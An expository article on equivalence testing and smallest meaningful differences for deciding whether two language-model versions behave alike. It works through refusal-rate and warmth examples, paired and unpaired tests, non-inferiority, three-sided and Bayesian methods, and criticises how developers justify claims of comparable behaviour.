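# Equivalence testing and smallest meaningful differences when declaring model versions behaviourally alike

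## Why "no significant difference" does not mean "the same"

Equivalence testing is a branch of statistics for showing that two things differ by less than a stated amount. It comes from drug research, where a manufacturer may want to show that a cheaper medicine works as well as an established one. It is also useful for large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, because developers replace these models often and then have to say whether the new one behaves like the old one. People often conclude that it does because an ordinary significance test shows no significant difference, but that result is much weaker evidence of similarity than it seems.

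Here, a model version means one fixed set of weights (the numbers that training produces) together with the settings under which a company serves it. A product name can cover several versions. OpenAI offered several dated versions under the name GPT-4o, and according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, it planned to withdraw the oldest from its developer interface in October 2026 while leaving others in place. Nobody can test the claim that "GPT-4o still behaves as it did" until someone specifies which versions it refers to.

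### Who claims that two versions are alike

Claims that two versions behave the same tend to appear when one is about to replace the other. OpenAI will retire GPT-5.6 on 23 December 2026 and make GPT-6.2 Sol the default in ChatGPT. Qué!'s *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026) described users protesting at the loss of their favourite, and Blake's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) reported that fans of the old model consider the replacement inferior. GPT-4o left ChatGPT in February 2026, and eight months later its supporters were still campaigning, some of them for OpenAI to release the weights. One campaigner quoted by 量子位 praised how the model kept up with jokes and tone, and said benchmark scores were worth little by comparison. If a company promises these users a successor with the same character, they will check that promise every day, on qualities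 that the company's own tests may not cover.

Firms that host models make a less visible claim of alike behaviour when they serve a compressed copy of a model, which stores each weight in fewer bits to run faster and cost less. A customer who chose the original for its test results relies on the copy behaving the same way.

Developers also carry safety evaluations over from one version to the next. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, its policy required a comprehensive evaluation only for a model "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo it, meaning either a fourfold increase in effective compute on risk-relevant tests or six months' accumulated fine-tuning and similar work. Opus 4.1 met neither condition, according to Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), so the company ran a voluntary set of automated tests. For behavioural traits it ran only a lightweight follow-up,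 aimed at large unexpected shifts, because it expected the way it had built the model to leave those traits largely unchanged. The two versions looked very similar, except that the new one cooperated with egregious misuse about 25% less often. In June 2026 Anthropic relied only on how the models were built when it said that Claude Fable 5 would be about as well aligned as Claude Mythos 5, because the two share an underlying model. That inference is reasonable to the extent that the weights determine behaviour, but serving settings can still differ.

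The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most capable general-purpose AI models, lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model under certain conditions. The new model's benchmark scores must be no higher than the reference's "within a negligible margin of error", and the developer must know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. The new model then needs no independent external evaluation, and the developer need not publish its Model Report. The Code does not quantify "negligible", although signatories must allow a sufficiently wide safety margin for measurement error.

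### What a comparison consists of

To compare two versions, an analyst collects one or more answers from each version to every prompt in a set, scores the answers and averages each version's scores. The score can be 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else, or a rating, such as warmth from 1 to 10. These ratings now often come from a judge model, which is another language model that grades the answers.

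The averages vary even when the model has not changed. A language model normally picks each next word at random from a weighted list, so it may refuse a borderline request once and comply the next time. The prompts are a sample of what people might type, and another sample would contain more or fewer borderline cases. A judge model can also give the same answer different grades. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) says that its evaluations "are subject to some variation". It adds that the figures for older models come from the latest versions of those models, so they may not match the figures OpenAI published at launch.

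This variation is easy to calculate for a simple score. Suppose a version refuses 10% of the requests in a large population, and an analyst tests it on 500 of them. The expected number of refusals is 50, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the expected value) of about 6.7. If the analyst tests the same version on 500 fresh requests, the two refusal rates will differ by two percentage points or more roughly three times in ten.

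### The terms of an ordinary test

Significance testing is the usual way to separate a real difference from this kind of noise. The analyst starts from a null hypothesis, usually that the true difference between the versions is exactly zero. The p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis and the analysis's other assumptions were true. By convention, a difference is "statistically significant" if the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, which *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) lists as a standard misreading.

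For large samples, the p-value is calculated from z, the observed difference divided by its standard error. The standard error is the typical size of the chance fluctuation in that difference. A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 gives a p-value below 0.05.

The effect size is how large the difference is, in raw units such as percentage points or in standard deviations. A confidence interval is the range of true differences compatible with the data at a stated error rate. A 95% interval usually excludes zero when the p-value is below 0.05 and contains it otherwise, though the two can disagree near the boundary because the usual formulas differ slightly. The interval is more informative than the p-value because the end farther from zero is the largest difference still compatible with the data.

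### Refusal rates at two sample sizes

In each of the two comparisons below, an old version and a new one receive independent sets of prompts and answer each prompt once.

| | Large comparison | Small comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts per version | 100,000 | 500 |
| Refusal rates, old and new | 10.0% and 10.5% | 10% and 14% |
| Difference | 0.5 points | 4 points |
| Standard error of the difference | 0.136 points | 2.06 points |
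| z | about 3.7 | about 1.95 |
| p-value | about 0.0002 | about 0.052 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.2 to 0.8 points | just below 0 to 8.0 points |

In the large comparison, the difference is almost certainly real, but it is only five extra refusals per thousand requests, which few users would notice. In the small comparison, the new version refused 70 times and the old one 50, a 40% increase that narrowly misses significance. A developer who relied on p-values alone would report a change in the large comparison and no change in the small one.

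The interval for the small comparison reaches up to eight points, so the results from those 500 prompts are compatible with almost no change and also with a refusal rate that has nearly doubled. That is a poor basis for calling two versions the same. The problem is worse with smaller samples. On 50 prompts per version, 5 refusals against 10 gives a z of 1.4 and a p-value of about 0.16, so even an observed doubling counts as "no significant difference". When two versions do differ, anyone who wants this result can make it more likely by testing fewer prompts.

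*Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a textbook chapter by Daniël Lakens, uses an example from psychology to isolate the effect of sample size. Two groups rate their mood, and their averages are 4.55 and 4.87, a difference of 0.32 points. The p-value is 0.42 with 15 people in each group and 0.003 with 200 in each group, even though the averages and spread are exactly the same.

Published claims about models have the same problem. In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI called the new model "comparable (i.e., not statistically significantly different)" to GPT-5.3 Instant in every category of disallowed content except gore and sexual material. The score is the share of answers that do not break policy. On hateful content it fell from 0.904 to 0.827, so the share of violating answers rose from 9.6% to 17.3%. On extremism it fell from 1.000 to 0.943. Both results count as comparable, yet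 a smaller fall on sexual content, from 0.857 to 0.806, counts as a significant change. The most likely reason is that the categories contain different numbers of prompts, but OpenAI gives no counts beside the scores. A reader therefore cannot tell whether the model's behaviour on hateful content stayed the same or the test had too few prompts to detect a change. OpenAI built these prompts to be difficult and cautions that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic, which affects how to interpret the absolute figures but does not make 0.904 and 0.827 equivalent.

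In the same card, OpenAI inferred from overlapping confidence intervals that the models did not differ meaningfully on a measure of gender bias. This inference is weaker still, because two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the models is significant. For example, refusal rates of 10.0% and 10.3% on 100,000 prompts each have overlapping 95% intervals, but the difference is significant (z = 2.2). Other claims are worded more loosely, as when OpenAI described GPT-5.4 Thinking as generally "on par" with GPT-5.2 Thinking on its disallowed-content tests, with significant improvements in two categories.

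### From zero to a difference that matters

The ordinary test is a poor fit here mainly because its null hypothesis is a true difference of exactly zero, which almost never holds for two versions with different weights. Any change to the weights slightly shifts the next-word probabilities on nearly every prompt, and two average refusal rates would be exactly equal only if all those shifts cancelled out. With enough prompts, the test will therefore find a significant difference between nearly any two such versions. When it does not, the usual reason is that the analyst used too few prompts.

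*Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, a 2026 study of what language models can report about their own computation, used a score on which 0.5 means guessing. According to the paper, with more than eleven thousand paired trials, even an effect far too small to matter would produce an interval that excludes 0.5, so a test against 0.5 would not have answered the researchers' question.

A non-significant result from a very large sample can be informative. If the comparison with 100,000 prompts per version had shown no significant difference, the analyst could have been fairly confident that the true gap was below roughly half a point. But that confidence comes from the narrow interval, which a reader can't recover from the words "not significant" alone.

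It is more useful to ask whether the difference is smaller than an amount that matters. Patra and Jha insist on choosing that amount before the data come in, because an analyst who has already seen a gap of four points can always choose five as the smallest gap that matters. A rise of half a percentage point in the refusal rate may not matter to a person who chats a few times a day, but for a company that handles a million requests a day it means 5,000 more refusals daily. A statistical test cannot settle which of these views to adopt, so the choice needs a separate justification.

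Lakens's chapter, *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, traces equivalence testing to the statisticians Hodges and Lehmann, who in 1954 proposed testing whether two averages differ by no more than "the smallest difference of practical interest". Drug researchers made the method routine. Westlake worked on it in 1972, and in 1987 Schuirmann formalised the procedure now known as two one-sided tests, in which the analyst tries to reject a difference as large as the chosen amount in each direction.

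Psychologists tried several times to import equivalence testing, but for decades the field mostly ignored it. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) found 108 articles in one psychology journal that contained the words "no effect", and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant test. He blamed the slow uptake partly on a lack of convenient software and of guidance on choosing the bounds. This changed with the replication crisis, when many published findings failed to reappear in repeated experiments. Researchers who found no effect when they repeated a study, such as one that had seemed to show people foreseeing the future, needed a way to say that any remaining effect was too small to care about.

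Researchers have begun to use equivalence testing on language models. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) tests all 28 pairings of eight high-scoring models against a bound of five percentage points, to get positive evidence that they are alike. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, reports differences that are significant but small, like the one in the large refusal comparison. On 900 matched puzzles, four of twelve models scored significantly differently in the two languages, but by 4.8 points at most, against a margin of ten. The paper calls this "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent". Ten points is a generous margin, though. With that margin, the two versions that refused 10% and 14% of 500 prompts would also pass as equivalent, because the whole confidence interval for their difference lies below ten points.

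## Running the two one-sided tests

Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test starts by assuming that the two versions differ by the margin or more. The analyst calls them equivalent only if the data are strong evidence against that assumption. With too few prompts the versions fail the test, so a developer who wants to call them equivalent has a reason to collect more data.

### Stating the claim

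Before running anything, the analyst writes down which score the claim concerns, which prompts and settings it covers, and whether a change in either direction would matter. For example, "The new version is as warm as the old one" might become "On requests for personal advice in English, at the chat app's settings, the versions' average warmth ratings differ by less than 0.15 on a scale from 1 to 7."

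The choice of prompts matters because the test generalises from the prompts in the set to others of the same kind. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, treats the prompts as a random sample from a larger population, and notes that without this assumption, the gap on those prompts is a fixed quantity that needs no test. The gap is fixed only if each version always gives the same answer to the same prompt. A test on a benchmark supports a claim about everyday use only to the extent that the benchmark resembles everyday use.

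Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, and an analyst may want to lower it to make scores less noisy. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this because it changes the behaviour under study. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and one across a set of true-or-false questions. At the normal temperature, it scores two thirds on average. At temperature zero, it always gives the more probable answer, and its average rises to three quarters. Two versions that match at temperature zero may therefore differ at the temperature users get.

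A change in warmth matters in both directions, since a colder version disappoints people and a warmer one may flatter them. For the share of coding tasks solved, only a fall is a problem. For refusals, the concern is a rise on harmless requests and a fall on dangerous ones. If only a worsening matters, the analyst can run a non-inferiority test, which is one of the two one-sided tests described below.

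### The two tests

Call the observed average difference *d* (new version minus old), its standard error SE and the margin *m*. The analyst tests two null hypotheses: that the true difference is −*m* or lower, and that it is +*m* or higher. Each has its own t statistic:

t(lower) = (*d* + *m*) / SE

t(upper) = (*d* − *m*) / SE

The statistics t(lower) and t(upper) measure how far *d* is from each edge of the margin, in standard errors, whereas an ordinary test of no difference uses *d* / SE. A t statistic works much like z, but its threshold is slightly stricter because the standard error is an estimate. For a 5% test on several hundred prompts, equivalence requires t(lower) above about 1.65 and t(upper) below about −1.65.

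If both tests reject, the analyst concludes that the true difference lies between −*m* and +*m*. If either fails to reject, the analyst has shown neither equivalence nor a meaningful difference. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, points out that a further study of the same two products could still show that they are equivalent. The bounds need not be symmetric, and Lakens gives −0.2 and 0.4 as an example. They are better stated in points on the scale than in standard deviations. According to *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, converting standard deviations into points requires the spread of the data under test, which biases the result.

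Equivalence requires both tests to reject, so the larger of their two p-values is the p-value of the whole procedure. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), which compares two ways of reading information from the internal states of ten models, reports this larger value.

The two one-sided tests need no correction, although running two tests usually calls for one because each adds another chance of a false positive. Suppose the true difference is exactly +*m*, so the versions are not equivalent. The test against +*m* will wrongly reject at most 5% of the time, and requiring the other test to reject as well cannot raise that figure. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) makes the argument in one line, stating that two events cannot both happen more often than either one happens.

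The same rule can be stated using a confidence interval. The test against +*m* rejects when *d* + 1.65 SE is below *m*, and the test against −*m* rejects when *d* − 1.65 SE is above −*m*. These limits are the ends of a 90% confidence interval, which leaves out 5% on each side. The versions therefore pass at the 5% level exactly when the whole 90% interval lies inside the margin. For other error rates, the matching confidence level is 100% minus twice the rate. *PRISM* (2026) examined five equivalence claims at once and allowed each an error rate of 1%, so it used 98% intervals.

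Comparing a 95% interval with the margin is the same as testing each side at 2.5%, which can change the result. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compares ratings of a small audio-adjustment model with those of GPT-4o mini on a five-point scale. The 90% interval for the difference runs from 0.002 to 0.229, inside the margin of 0.25, so the two models pass the equivalence test. A 95% interval from the same data would run from about −0.02 to just over 0.25, so they would narrowly fail.

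### A warmth score on 400 prompts

Suppose two versions answer the same 400 prompts and a judge model rates the warmth of each answer from 1 to 7. The new version scores 0.06 higher on average. The differences between the two scores on each prompt have a standard deviation of 0.9, and the analyst has fixed a margin of 0.15.

The standard error is 0.9 divided by the square root of 400, or 0.045. The observed difference is 0.21 above the lower edge of the margin and 0.09 below the upper edge. Dividing these distances by the standard error gives t statistics of 4.67 and −2.00. Both pass the threshold, and the larger p-value is 0.023. The 90% interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.13, which is inside the margin, so the versions pass the equivalence test.

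In this paired design, both versions answer the same prompts, and the analysis uses the difference between their scores on each prompt. If the analyst ignored the pairing and treated the scores as two separate samples, each with a standard deviation of 1.2, the standard error would be √(1.2²/400 + 1.2²/400) = 0.085.

| | Paired analysis | Unpaired analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference | 0.06 | 0.06 |
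| Standard error | 0.045 | 0.085 |
| t(lower) | 4.67 | 2.47 |
| t(upper) | −2.00 | −1.06 |
| Larger p-value | 0.023 | 0.14 |
| 90% interval | −0.01 to 0.13 | −0.08 to 0.20 |
| Result with a margin of 0.15 | Equivalent | Inconclusive |

The answers are the same in both columns. Most of the spread in each version's scores comes from the prompts, because a message about a bereavement draws a warmer answer from either version than a question about tax. Subtracting one score from the other on each prompt cancels this shared part. In general, the variance of the differences (the square of their standard deviation) is

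SD₁² + SD₂² − 2 × *r* × SD₁ × SD₂

where *r* is the correlation between the two versions' scores. Here *r* is about 0.72. Successive versions of one model often agree on which prompts call for which behaviour, so pairing usually helps. Across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that a paired test for a difference typically needed less than half as many prompts as an unpaired one. In the warmth example, an unpaired comparison would need about 1,400 prompts per version to reach the same precision.

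Researchers do not always use paired tests when they could. The equivalence tests in *Response drift across frontier large language models* use Welch's t-test, which is unpaired, on 62 values per model, one for each question. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports paired tests as its main results and unpaired tests as a check, and both lead to the same conclusions.

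A paired test also requires records that link each item's results across conditions. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) kept the result for each test item but did not link the results across conditions, so it ran the equivalence test on the averages of three runs instead. Three averages show how much scores vary from run to run, but they give little information about how the difference would change with another set of items.

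Lakens's chapter recommends always stating the margin with the result and avoiding words such as "similar" or "comparable". For the warmth example, an analyst could write: "The average difference in warmth was 0.06 points (90% interval −0.01 to 0.13). We rejected differences of 0.15 points or more in either direction (p = 0.023)." This wording allows for the new version being slightly warmer, which the data don't rule out.

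### When only a worsening matters

A non-inferiority test uses only one of the two tests. If a higher score is better, the analyst tests the hypothesis that the true difference is −*m* or lower, and rejects it if the lower end of the 90% interval is above −*m*. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends this when a candidate has advantages that the score does not measure, such as lower cost. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) counts a method as an efficiency gain if it is non-inferior on the outcome and uses less of at least one resource, such as computing time.

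*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tests whether compressing coding models to a four-bit format makes them solve fewer of 542 tasks, with a margin of three points. The 3-billion-parameter model passed easily (p < 0.001). The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models narrowly missed, each with p = 0.051 after a correction for testing several sizes. For those two models, the data could not rule out a three-point loss, but they do not show that compression caused one.

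"Non-inferior" is a slightly misleading name, because a non-inferior version can still be worse, as long as the loss is smaller than the margin. Non-inferiority is also easier to show than equivalence. In the unpaired warmth analysis, the interval runs from −0.08 to 0.20, which is inconclusive for equivalence. If only a loss of warmth mattered, the version would pass on the same data, since −0.08 is above the margin of −0.15. An analyst who chooses the direction after seeing the results can turn an inconclusive result into a pass, so the written claim should state which direction was chosen.

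### Combining the result with a test against zero

Analysts often report an ordinary test of no difference alongside the equivalence test. Each can be significant or not, which gives four possible outcomes. The warmth examples in the table use the standard error of 0.045 from the paired analysis unless noted otherwise.

| Equivalence test | Test against zero | Conclusion | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
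| Significant | Not significant | Equivalent, with no difference detected | Warmth differs by 0.06, margin 0.15 |
| Significant | Significant | Different but equivalent | Refusals rise from 10.0% to 10.5% on 100,000 prompts per version, margin 1 point |
| Not significant | Significant | Different, and possibly by enough to matter | Warmth differs by 0.12, margin 0.15 |
| Not significant | Not significant | Inconclusive | Warmth differs by 0.06, unpaired analysis, margin 0.15 |

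Two versions are "different but equivalent" when a difference exists and is smaller than the margin. In the refusal example, the 90% interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.7 points, which excludes both zero and one point. With enough prompts, this is the usual result for two versions that behave almost alike. The mood example in Lakens's chapter gives the same result with 200 people per group and a margin of 0.5 points, because the difference test and the equivalence test (p = 0.048) are both significant. With 15 people per group, neither test is significant and the study provides very little information.

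In the third row of the table, the average difference in warmth is 0.12, with a 90% interval from about 0.05 to 0.19. The new version is almost certainly warmer, but the true difference could be above or below 0.15. So a significant difference combined with a failed equivalence test does not show that the difference is meaningful.

Before equivalence tests became standard in drug trials, researchers tested only for a difference from zero. They declared two products equivalent if the difference was not significant and they estimated that the study had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the margin. A developer makes a similar argument when they defend "no significant difference" by saying the evaluation was well powered.

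Schuirmann showed that this rule can fail a study for being more precise. Suppose the margin is 20 units and the observed difference is 10. Under the old rule, a small study with a standard error of 6 would count as showing equivalence, but a more precise study with a standard error of 2 would not, because the difference of 10 would be statistically significant. The two one-sided tests give the opposite results. The precise study passes because its 90% interval runs from about 6 to 14, within the margin, and the imprecise one fails because its interval runs from about −1 to 21, past 20. The old rule also has no fixed error rate. When the true difference is at the edge of the margin, the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence can reach nearly 10% in a study of about 40 people, and the maximum approaches 20% as studies get larger.

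### Three-sided testing

To show that two versions differ by enough to matter, an analyst needs a minimum-effect test, which reverses the hypotheses of an equivalence test. It rejects all the differences that are too small to matter if the whole confidence interval lies beyond the margin. An observed difference of 0.25 in warmth would pass, because its 95% interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.34. Users who want to show that a replacement has lost its predecessor's character need this test, because a developer's failed equivalence test would not show it.

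Isager and Fitzgerald (2024), in *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance*, recommend running both kinds of test together, a procedure that Goeman, Solari and Stijnen developed for medical statistics in 2010. At a 5% error rate it has four possible conclusions:

- The score is meaningfully lower if the whole 95% interval is below −*m*.
- The versions are equivalent if the whole 90% interval is between −*m* and +*m*.
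- The score is meaningfully higher if the whole 95% interval is above +*m*.
- In every other case the result is inconclusive.

The tests for a meaningful difference use a wider interval than the equivalence test because, if the true difference is inside the margin, the analyst could wrongly call the new version either meaningfully lower or meaningfully higher. Allowing a 2.5% chance of each mistake keeps the total at 5%. The equivalence test keeps its usual 90% interval, so adding the other tests does not make equivalence harder to show.

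An estimate outside the margin is not enough to claim a meaningful change. In an example by Isager and Fitzgerald, a company tries a sales tactic and treats changes of less than $10,000 a month per branch as negligible. Branches using the tactic sell $15,500 less, with a standard error of $3,000. The 95% interval runs from a drop of about $21,400 to one of about $9,600, which is within the margin, so the result is inconclusive and the company should collect more data. If the true difference exactly equals the margin, more data will not help, and any firm conclusion would be an error.

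In three-sided testing, the test against zero is optional. An earlier version of the tutorial by Isager and Fitzgerald suggests keeping it if the margin may change later, and otherwise giving priority to the tests against the margin. There is often a case for keeping it when comparing model versions, since a small but real shift may matter to a later user with stricter needs.

### Refusals and other yes-or-no scores

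Many behavioural scores are binary, such as whether the model refused or whether its answer was right. The difference between two versions' scores on the same prompt is then −1, 0 or 1, with 0 meaning that they agree. If *p* is the share of prompts on which they disagree and *d* is the difference between their overall rates, the standard deviation of the per-prompt differences is √(*p* − *d*²). When the rates are nearly equal, this is close to √*p*. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) uses √*p* to plan tests.

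Suppose the old version refuses 100 of 1,000 prompts and the new one refuses 106. Both versions refuse 75 of the same prompts, so only the old version refuses 25 and only the new one refuses 31. The refusal rates differ by 0.6 percentage points, and the versions disagree on 5.6% of prompts. The standard error is 0.75 points and the 90% interval runs from about −0.6 to 1.8 points, so the versions pass with a margin of two points. If we treated the results as separate samples, the interval would run from −1.6 to 2.8 points and the versions would fail.

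These formulas rely on a normal approximation, which breaks down when disagreements are rare. If two versions agree on all 50 prompts in a small test, the estimated standard error is zero. The interval shrinks to a single point and the versions pass at any margin, although a true disagreement rate of 5% would produce full agreement about once in 13 such tests. Some paired score tests avoid this problem by calculating the standard error as if the true difference equalled the margin. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* uses a paired score test for non-inferiority and McNemar's exact test, which uses only the prompts where two models disagree, to test for no difference. McNemar's test is common in model evaluation, but as with any test of no difference, a non-significant result does not show equivalence.

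When a result is near a threshold, the choice of method can change the conclusion. Kotawala describes two models that differ by 0.46 points on about 10,000 questions. The difference is significant by one version of McNemar's test (p = 0.049) but not by another (p = 0.054). This disagreement matters less in an equivalence test with a margin of one point, which the models would pass either way because the 90% interval for the difference runs from about 0.1 to 0.8 points.

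A bootstrap interval requires no formula. For the warmth data, the analyst draws 400 prompts at random from the original 400, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average difference. After several thousand repetitions, the 5th and 95th percentiles of these averages form a 90% interval. Each draw has to keep the two versions' scores for a prompt together, or the benefit of pairing is lost.

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many questions and reserves it for complicated statistics or sampling schemes. Calibration error, which measures how far a model's confidence departs from its accuracy, is one such statistic because it does not average separate scores for each question. *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck* appropriately uses a paired bootstrap, with margins fixed in advance, to compare ways of measuring calibration. It reports equivalence for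 one change, whose effect was far below the margin. All three of its comparisons on a 198-question benchmark were inconclusive, and the interval for one of them excluded zero.

Bootstrapping does not help when the test finds no disagreements, because every resample of identical results is also identical. It also does not determine which interval to use. Singh reports two compressed copies of one model that scored 0.58 points apart on 1,000 maths problems, with a 95% bootstrap interval from −2.24 to 1.34 points. The 95% interval extends beyond a two-point margin, but the equivalence test would use the 90% interval, whose lower end would be close to −2 by a rough calculation. Singh therefore records no verdict.

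### What counts as one observation

The formulas assume that the observations are independent. When two model versions are compared, each prompt normally counts as one observation. An analyst who collects five answers per version to each of 400 prompts therefore has 2,000 answers from each version but only 400 observations. The right procedure is to average each version's five scores on each prompt, subtract one version's average from the other's, and run the test on the 400 differences.

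Treating all 2,000 answers as independent makes the interval too narrow. This mistake produces false differences in an ordinary significance test, but in an equivalence test it produces false claims of sameness, which helps a developer who wants to pass.

The size of the error depends on how strongly answers to the same prompt are correlated. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the standard formula. The variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + ρ(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of answers per prompt and ρ is the correlation between them. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) audited flattery and excessive agreement in three generations of Google's Gemini models, using 8,830 responses to 350 prompts, or about 25 per prompt. If the correlation were only 0.17, the variance of the average would be about five times what it would be for independent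 responses, and intervals that ignored the repetition would be about 2.3 times too narrow. In a paired comparison, the relevant correlation is between the differences on a prompt. It may be smaller because subtraction removes what the versions share.

Prompts may not be independent, since a set may contain several questions about one passage or translations of a single question. Miller found that allowing for such groups made the standard error about three times as large on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions in 588 groups, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test. Safety tests may be especially prone to this problem. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) notes that people who write adversarial prompts often build a series of them around one weakness, and near-duplicates add little information. When prompts come in groups, the analyst should calculate the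 standard error from the groups or resample whole groups in the bootstrap. This works poorly with few groups. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb of about 50 groups and warns that with 11 to 20 groups, a nominal 5% test can have an error rate of 8% to 12%.

The right unit also depends on the claim. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) distinguishes the unit an analyst observes, usually one response, from the unit the conclusion is about. Responses within one conversation share a history, so in a test of long conversations the unit is the conversation. If a company claims that its compression method preserves model behaviour in general, the unit is the model, and thousands of prompts put to a single compressed model count as one observation.

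### The Bayesian version

The equivalence test has a close Bayesian counterpart. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution describing which differences are plausible before the test, and combines it with the data to get the posterior, a distribution over possible true differences. The margin defines a region of practical equivalence (ROPE), and the analyst checks how much of the posterior lies inside it.

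Researchers use several decision rules. One requires an interval holding the most credible values, often 95% of the posterior, to fall inside the region. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026) labels a comparison "better", "worse" or "practically equivalent" if that outcome has a probability above 95%, and otherwise leaves it unresolved. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), which checks whether a statistical model reproduces observed behaviour, accepts a match when more than 97.5% of the distribution is inside the region, rejects it when less than 2.5% is, and leaves the result undecided in between.

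A prior that treats all differences as equally plausible gives almost the same results as the two one-sided tests. In the paired warmth example, the probability that the true difference lies inside ±0.15 is about 98%, and in the unpaired analysis it is about 85%. Many readers will find these figures easier to understand than p-values.

The prior can also change the verdict. Suppose the developer expects successive versions to differ little and uses a prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. The probability of equivalence in the unpaired analysis then rises from 85% to 96%, enough to pass a 95% rule. If earlier updates changed warmth this little, the prior adds useful information, but a user who suspects that this update is unusual has no reason to accept that prior. Lakens's chapter advises checking whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable priors, and notes that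 the usual interval widths have no firm justification unless the analyst works out how often they lead to mistakes.

The margin matters as much as before. *Fusion or Confusion?* (2025) compares methods for combining several kinds of data, using three equivalence regions. For one pair of methods, the same posterior gives a probability of equivalence of 0.28 with a region of ±0.5 points, 0.67 with ±1 and 0.95 with ±2.

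Lindley (1998), in *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials*, takes the Bayesian approach further by arguing that declaring two drugs equivalent is a decision as well as an inference, so the analyst should weigh the losses from each possible mistake. In his simple trial, this gives very different results from the usual significance tests. The same argument applies to model versions. Wrongly approving a compressed model for casual chat does much less harm than wrongly carrying a safety evaluation over to a new version, yet a 5% test applies the same standard to both unless someone changes the margin or the error rate. However, few developers could put agreed numbers on those losses, and a fixed test is easier for outsiders to check.

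### Reading the interval without the test

Equivalence only requires the 90% interval to fall inside the margin, so the t statistics and p-values are arithmetically superfluous. Schuirmann calls the interval check and the two one-sided tests operationally identical, and Lakens leaves readers free to use the interval. An analyst who fixes the margin and confidence level in advance and then checks the interval has run the test.

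The objection fails if it means that someone can judge whether an interval is narrow enough after seeing it, because any finite interval fits inside some margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares ten pairs of language-model designs at three margins. Five pairs are equivalent at the strictest margin of 0.02 (in units of prediction error), and all ten are at 0.03. Someone who chose between these margins after seeing the results could report either finding.

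*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) handles this problem well. For each result, it reports the smallest margin that the 90% interval would fit inside and calls this an "exclusion bound" instead of a finding of equivalence. The bound shows which differences the data rule out, but not whether the remaining differences matter. In one comparison the bound was 0.427 standard deviations, and the paper treats bounds larger than a defensible margin as inconclusive. *PRISM* is similarly open about its margin of seven points, which a reviewer had suggested. It labels the analysis exploratory because the researchers had already seen the main results and had not established that seven points was negligible.

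Publishing the interval also lets readers apply a different margin. In the paired warmth example, the 90% interval extends to 0.13, so the versions correctly pass the developer's test at 0.15 but do not pass for a user who cares about differences of 0.10.

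## Where a margin can come from

Whether anyone should accept the result of the warmth comparison depends on why the analyst chose a margin of 0.15. That reason has to come from outside the test, from the smallest meaningful difference, which is the smallest difference that would matter for a stated purpose. Psychologists call this the smallest effect size of interest.

Many researchers don't justify the margin they choose. *When are scientific findings deemed practically or theoretically relevant?* (Riesthuis and Cribbie, 2025) reviewed 42 psychology articles that used minimum-effect tests, which need a threshold just as equivalence tests do. Of the 60 thresholds in these articles, 17 had no justification and 15 came from effect sizes in earlier studies, which don't establish how large an effect must be to matter. Only 12 drew on research into which effects are meaningful. Justification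 was even rarer in a 2024 review of equivalence tests by Marshall and colleagues, which the paper cites. Only 23 of the 122 studies in that review justified their margins.

An analyst can justify a margin by appealing to convention, measurement noise, people's own reports of change, the consequences of a wrong decision, expert consensus or regulation. Only some of these can show that a difference is too small to matter, while the rest can show at most that it is too small to measure.

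### Conventional effect sizes

The quickest choice is a margin of 0.2 or 0.5 standard deviations. These figures come from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who labelled effects of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 standard deviations small, medium and large. Anvari and Lakens point out in *Using Anchor-Based Methods to Determine the Smallest Effect Size of Interest* that Cohen called the labels "arbitrary conventions", for use only when nothing better is available.

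The convention can fail badly for refusal rates. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the rate. For a version that refuses 10% of requests, this is 0.30, so a margin of 0.2 standard deviations is six percentage points. A new version could refuse nearly 16% of requests and still be declared equivalent. If the old version refuses 1% of requests, the same margin is about two points, so the refusal rate could almost triple.

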